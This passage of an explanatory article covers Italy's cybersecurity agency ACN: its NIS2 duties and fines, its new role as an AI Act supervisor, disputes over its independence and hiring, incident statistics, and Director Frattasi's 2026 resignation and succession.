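An essential company that neglects its security or fails to report an incident risks a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an important company, the limits are 7 million euros and 1.4%. Public administrations can be fined up to 125,000 euros. Failing to register carries a separate fine, up to 0.1% of turnover for an essential company. Directors must approve their organisation's security measures and take training. ACN can temporarily bar managers from their posts if their organisation ignores a formal order from the agency.

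The duties came into force in stages:

| Date | What organisations had to do |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Register for the first time, then renew the registration every January and February |
| April 2025 | Begin preparing, once ACN had told them that they were on its list |
| January 2026 | Start reporting serious incidents under the NIS2 rules |
| May and June 2026 | Send ACN a list of their activities and services, ranked by importance |
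| October 2026 | Have the basic security measures in place |

The 2026 deadlines to start reporting incidents and complete security measures apply to organisations that ACN placed on its list in April 2025. Organisations added later have nine months from ACN's notice to start reporting and 18 months to complete the measures.

This timetable strengthens the argument Frattasi had made to parliament. Under law 90, large towns, health authorities and transport companies had to report incidents from January 2025. If parliament had waited for NIS2, as some experts wanted, the duty would have begun a year later.

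In April 2025 ACN set out the basic measures in detail. Important entities had to adopt 37 measures with 87 requirements, and essential entities 43 measures with 116 requirements. The measures include keeping an inventory of equipment and software, controlling who can access systems, checking suppliers, making backups and preparing a plan for incidents.

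## The AI mandate, the disputes and the resignation, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, while ACN was still applying NIS2 to some 22,000 organisations, parliament passed Law 132/2025, which made ACN and AgID, the government's digital agency, Italy's national AI authorities. Their main task is to apply the AI Act, the EU regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others it classes as high-risk.

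### How the law divides AI supervision

Under article 20 of the law, published in Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), AgID promotes the development of AI and approves the outside bodies that certify AI systems. ACN supervises the systems, carries out inspections, imposes fines and acts as Italy's contact point for the EU institutions. The financial regulators still supervise AI in their sector, so the Bank of Italy is responsible for supervising a bank's use of AI to decide who gets a loan. The data protection and communications authorities also keep their existing powers.

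Parliament put ACN in charge of supervising AI systems generally, "also" in order to protect cybersecurity. Its remit therefore extends beyond security and includes, for example, software that is secure but unfairly rejects job applicants. ACN's *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026) describes the agency's job more narrowly, as supervising systems that pose risks to public safety, digital infrastructure or the state's strategic interests. If ACN's inspectors work from that description, they may pay little attention to discrimination.

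Article 24 left the details of ACN's powers to government decrees, due within twelve months. The decrees were to let the agency demand information from suppliers of AI systems, inspect them remotely or on site, without warning if necessary, and check how they test high-risk systems in real conditions. The agency was also to impose the AI Act's fines, which reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and 15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

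The cabinet first voted on the decree about three weeks after Frattasi resigned, so he led Italy's AI supervisor for almost eight months without these powers. During that time, ACN's staff took part in the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate with the European Commission, and helped draft the technical standards that inspectors would need.

Parliament also asked ACN to promote AI as a resource for cyber defence, if necessary in partnership with private companies. The agency sends a representative to the governing bodies of public venture capital funds, which may invest up to a billion euros in AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. The agency could therefore have a say in financing a company that it later has to inspect. Parliament provided no extra money for the supervision.

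### The argument over independence

Both agencies answer to the government. Deputati PD, the Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, argued that a government agency cannot manage AI, whoever is prime minister, and that dividing the powers would add to the confusion. The group wanted a single independent authority. The party's senators had already proposed one in a September 2024 bill, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024). That authority would cover both AI and technologies that act on the brain.

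This objection matters most where the state uses AI, because ACN may have to inspect a ministry's system while its director depends on the prime minister for the job. The directors of the two agencies coordinate through a committee in the prime minister's office, whose third permanent member is the head of that office's digital department. The law provides no neutral body to settle disagreements between the agencies. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but lets each country decide how to organise them.

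Alfredo Mantovano, the delegated undersecretary, defended the government's approach on 10 June 2026, after the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two AI decrees. *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (Briotti, 2026) reports that he said the decrees put the EU regulation into effect and came from constant dialogue with the EU, and that Italy was the first country with a comprehensive national law on AI. He defended the law's legality and speed but did not explain how ACN could resist pressure from a prime minister.

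The practical case for the government's choice was better. ACN already had inspectors and a procedure for fines, whereas a new authority would have needed money, staff and time. The independent data protection authority can still act when an AI system misuses personal data. But these are stronger reasons for using ACN's expertise than for letting the prime minister dismiss its head.

Police use of facial recognition in public places divided the governing parties that summer. On 4 August the cabinet approved the decree applying the AI Act, with changes made after the EU intervened, as reported in Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

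### What Frattasi said about AI

Frattasi had supported a role for ACN in AI since at least 3 April 2024, when he defended an article on the subject in the bill that became law 90. He discussed it again in the introduction to the agency's report for 2025, which reached parliament on 19 May 2026, a day or two before he resigned.

In the introduction, he wrote that AI, robotics and data science had greatly increased what people could do with digital technology, while attackers had become much more aggressive. He said cybercrime had become more harmful because attackers had new offensive tools and were using disruptive technologies to misuse existing ones. He gave no example of an attack that used AI and no estimate of how common such attacks were.

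He described the AI Act as the high point of a constant chase between technology and regulation, and expected further changes to make compliance simpler. On the security of AI systems, he said only that a group of G7 cyber experts, set up on Italy's initiative, had discussed how to protect them at its 2025 meetings in Canada. The report's main text, which he did not sign, warns more specifically that attackers can alter how an AI system works and make it unreliable.

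Frattasi also spoke about dependence on foreign technology and wanted Italy to contribute to a European "stack", a full set of European technologies from computing hardware to software. His main example was Megaride, a supercomputer that ACN inaugurated in June 2025 with Cineca, a consortium of Italian universities and public bodies. Companies, researchers and people working on national security can use it.

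The agency also proposed a decree, which the prime minister issued on 30 April 2025, that favours trusted suppliers in state purchases affecting national security. Bidders list every component of their products, and public buyers give extra points if the components come from trusted countries. ACN supplies software that checks the list. The trusted countries include all members of the EU and NATO, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland. The rule may reduce the use of Chinese equipment, but it does not reduce dependence on American companies, because the United States belongs to NATO.

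Frattasi did not discuss loss of human control over advanced AI, or other dangers beyond cybersecurity and crime, in the introduction, but a short preface to an agency's annual report is weak evidence of what he thought about them. He answered questions from Copasir for up to an hour and three-quarters on 21 October 2025, four weeks after the AI law was published. The minutes, in Comitato parlamentare per la sicurezza della Repubblica (2025), list the speakers but not what they said.

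### Hiring, breaches and the armed forces

In 2025 the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano accused the agency of nepotism. According to Startmag's summary of the newspaper's investigations, ACN had over the years hired relatives and friends of politicians and senior officials, often with CVs that did not match their duties, and paid them very high salaries. Frattasi was not solely to blame, since the law ties ACN's pay to that of the Bank of Italy and Baldoni had recruited many of the staff. But the agency kept growing under Frattasi, and he was responsible for any unqualified people it hired in that period.

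Il Fatto also reported that anyone could find the private telephone numbers of Italy's highest officials online. The report was awkward for the agency, whose job includes warning others about exposed data. Frattasi's staff called the story a hoax, but the newspaper insisted it was true.

Several serious breaches added to the criticism. After hackers broke into Almaviva, an IT contractor, sensitive data belonging to the state railways appeared on the dark web. According to Startmag, intruders may have controlled the security system at the Uffizi Galleries in Florence since the summer of 2025. The story came out only in February 2026, when news reports around the world showed bricked-up underground entrances and described the transfer of Medici treasures to a Bank of Italy vault. In early May 2026, IT failures disrupted justice offices across the country.

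ACN did not run any of these networks, and the first NIS2 deadline for basic security measures was still months away, so a breach at a contractor or a museum does not by itself show that the agency failed. The press accounts do not establish that ACN noticed the intrusions too late or responded badly, which would be fairer criticisms. Neither Startmag nor Perrone reported a reply from the agency about Almaviva or the Uffizi.

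According to Perrone, Frattasi presented the Milan-Cortina Winter Olympics of February 2026 as proof that Italy's system of protection worked. Attackers tried to overwhelm official websites with traffic, especially in the first days, but did not disrupt digital services. This was an achievement for ACN, the armed forces, the postal police and the intelligence services, which had worked together on the defence. However, floods of traffic are easy to notice, so success against them is little evidence of how well the agency could find an intruder who stays hidden for months, as the Uffizi's intruder allegedly did.

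He also pointed to the agency's results for 2025. Recorded events that may do harm had risen by 38%, but incidents, meaning events with a confirmed impact, had risen by only 7%. ACN had completed 60 of the 82 measures in the national cybersecurity strategy, and its tests of products for sensitive networks had found dozens of flaws previously unknown to the manufacturers. The small rise in incidents is the most notable result, because the reporting duty under law 90 began that year and should have pushed the number up. But the figures cannot show how much ACN contributed to it, since attackers may have chosen easier methods or done less damage.

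Another dispute was about who should conduct cyber operations. In September 2025 Nino Minardo, chairman of the Chamber's defence committee, presented a bill to give the armed forces a more active role, which some saw as a step towards a corps of military hackers. The bill made no progress, which Perrone attributed partly to Mantovano's distrust of it. This fits poorly with the idea that Mantovano was working against the agency, because a stronger military role could have reduced ACN's influence.

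### The figures for early 2026

Shortly before Frattasi resigned, the agency's monthly statistics appeared to show a sharp deterioration. Perrone gave the totals for February and March, and January's can be estimated from the percentage changes he reported.

| Month in 2026 | Events | Incidents | Incidents as a share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 224 | about 109 | 49% |
| February | 435 | 174 | 40% |
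| March | 436 | 313 | 72% |

Between February and March, the number of events hardly changed while incidents rose by 80%.

Perrone attributed the growth mainly to NIS2. The duty to report had begun only in January, and some organisations learned the procedure faster than others. An attack that a factory owner would have kept quiet about in 2025 now entered the statistics, although the danger to the factory was the same.

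However, new reports would raise both events and incidents, so they do not explain why events stayed level in March. The Olympics may explain the difference. Attacks on official websites during the Games would have raised February's events without adding many incidents, because most did no damage. Those attacks would then have fallen after the Games, just as more companies began to report. This would fit the figures, but the monthly totals do not separate the two effects.

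Startmag asked whether the increase had a cause other than wider reporting. To find out, ACN would have to compare the same organisations before and after the new duty began. Without that comparison, the figures are poor evidence either way about whether Italy became less safe under Frattasi.

### The resignation and the succession

Frattasi resigned for "personal reasons" in May 2026, almost a year early. It is unclear from press accounts whether he resigned on the 20th or the 21st.

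Few journalists accepted the official reason as the full explanation. Startmag wrote that the resignation ended long-rumoured tensions between Frattasi and Mantovano. ThreatCluster's *Bruno Frattasi Resigns as Director of Italy's Cybersecurity Agency Amid Internal Strife*, an automated summary of a report in Quotidiano Nazionale, mentions rising costs, conflict over a plan to reorganise the agency and worsening relations with "the Republic's security authority". That phrase almost certainly refers to Mantovano, whose formal title is delegated authority for the security of the Republic. The summary does not explain what the reorganisation would have changed or who opposed it.

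The accounts of a rift are plausible. Mantovano had the main say in choosing the agency's director, according to Perrone, and Baldoni's departure in 2023 had also prompted reports of disagreement with Mantovano. But none of these accounts quotes Frattasi or Mantovano about a rift. In the introduction that reached parliament on 19 May, Frattasi thanked the government for its "full support". Officials usually write such things, and he had probably written the text some time earlier, so it is weak evidence against the rumours.

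Andrea Quacivi, the former chief executive of Sogei, the Economy Ministry's IT company, was the favourite to replace Frattasi. The other leading candidate was Lamberto Giannini, who held Frattasi's old post as prefect of Rome. Perrone expected the cabinet to decide as early as that Friday, 22 May. Startmag soon described Quacivi as the new director, though neither account gives the date he took office.

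Quacivi has a degree in economics. He worked for the consulting firm Arthur Andersen and the telephone company Wind before joining Sogei in 2007, and became its chief executive ten years later. He also sits on the board of the foundation that runs Italy's national centre for supercomputing and quantum computing. He had experience managing large public IT systems, which a professor or a prefect would not normally have.

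By November Quacivi was warning of a more specific AI threat than Frattasi had described. According to Trevi (2026), in *Agenzia cyber*, ACN had observed campaigns in which AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, attacked networks quickly and without pause. Quacivi told senior managers that delaying updates and repairs could now be "fatal". The agency advised them to update or disconnect exposed systems as soon as possible, give each account only the access it needs, and limit bulk data exports.

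As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Frattasi has taken another public post.

### The debate over skills in November 2026

That autumn, hackers attacked the refrigerators of many Italian supermarkets, and bomb threats forced several flights to divert. Paolo Zangrillo, the minister for public administration, said the state needed more hackers to defend itself but could not afford them because they earned an average of a million euros a year. Public salaries, including those at ACN, cannot exceed 311,000 euros.

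Il Post's *Perché l'Italia fatica a trovare esperti di sicurezza informatica* (2026) showed that his figure was far too high. A cybersecurity expert in Italy typically earns between 40,000 and 50,000 euros before tax, and senior specialists start at about 65,000. Pierluigi Paganini, who directs a cybersecurity observatory at Unipegaso university, said the cap affected only a few top posts. He thought public bodies lost mid-level technicians because the jobs offered too few chances to learn, experiment and work with other experts. Stefano Zanero, who teaches computer security at the Politecnico di Milano, said many of his students had gone abroad for better careers as well as better pay.

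On 13 November la Repubblica published Vitale's interview with Vittorio Colao, who had helped create ACN as Mario Draghi's innovation minister. In the extracts Dagospia republished as *Colao* (Vitale, 2026), he said the sector needed more engineers and computer scientists and "a bit fewer" lawyers and economists. He complained that Italians were good at certificates and formalities but neglected substance, and said they should worry less about certified email and more about infrastructure. His model was Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which works regularly with companies and public bodies. He thought Italy would need at least ten years to build something similar, and more money than a single EU recovery plan could provide.

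Colao also said that AI had made the need for staff and money more urgent, because attacks had grown in scale and left less time to react (Pace, 2026, *Serve un'accelerazione, più ingegneri e meno giuristi per la sfida hacker*).

Colao did not name Frattasi, who has a law degree, in the published extracts, so his remark about lawyers was not necessarily a judgement on him. Frattasi had left almost six months earlier, and the agency's new director was an economist. Colao was answering a question about whether ACN still followed its original mission, and his complaint about formalities applies to a system of certificates, registers and deadlines, much of which comes from EU law.

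ACN's own management wanted a broader mix of people. In July, L'Opinionista's *Crescono gli attacchi informatici ma mancano i "difensori"* (2026) had reported deputy director Nunzia Ciardi's description of the growing number of attacks on hospitals, companies and public offices, and summed up the agency's message as a need for both technicians and humanities graduates. The agency needs lawyers because it writes rules for thousands of organisations and fines those that break them, but it also needs people who can tell whether a company's security works, and these are harder to find. According to Eurostat figures that Il Post cited, Italy has 1.4 graduates in computing and communications for every thousand people aged 25 to 34, compared with a European average of 3.8.
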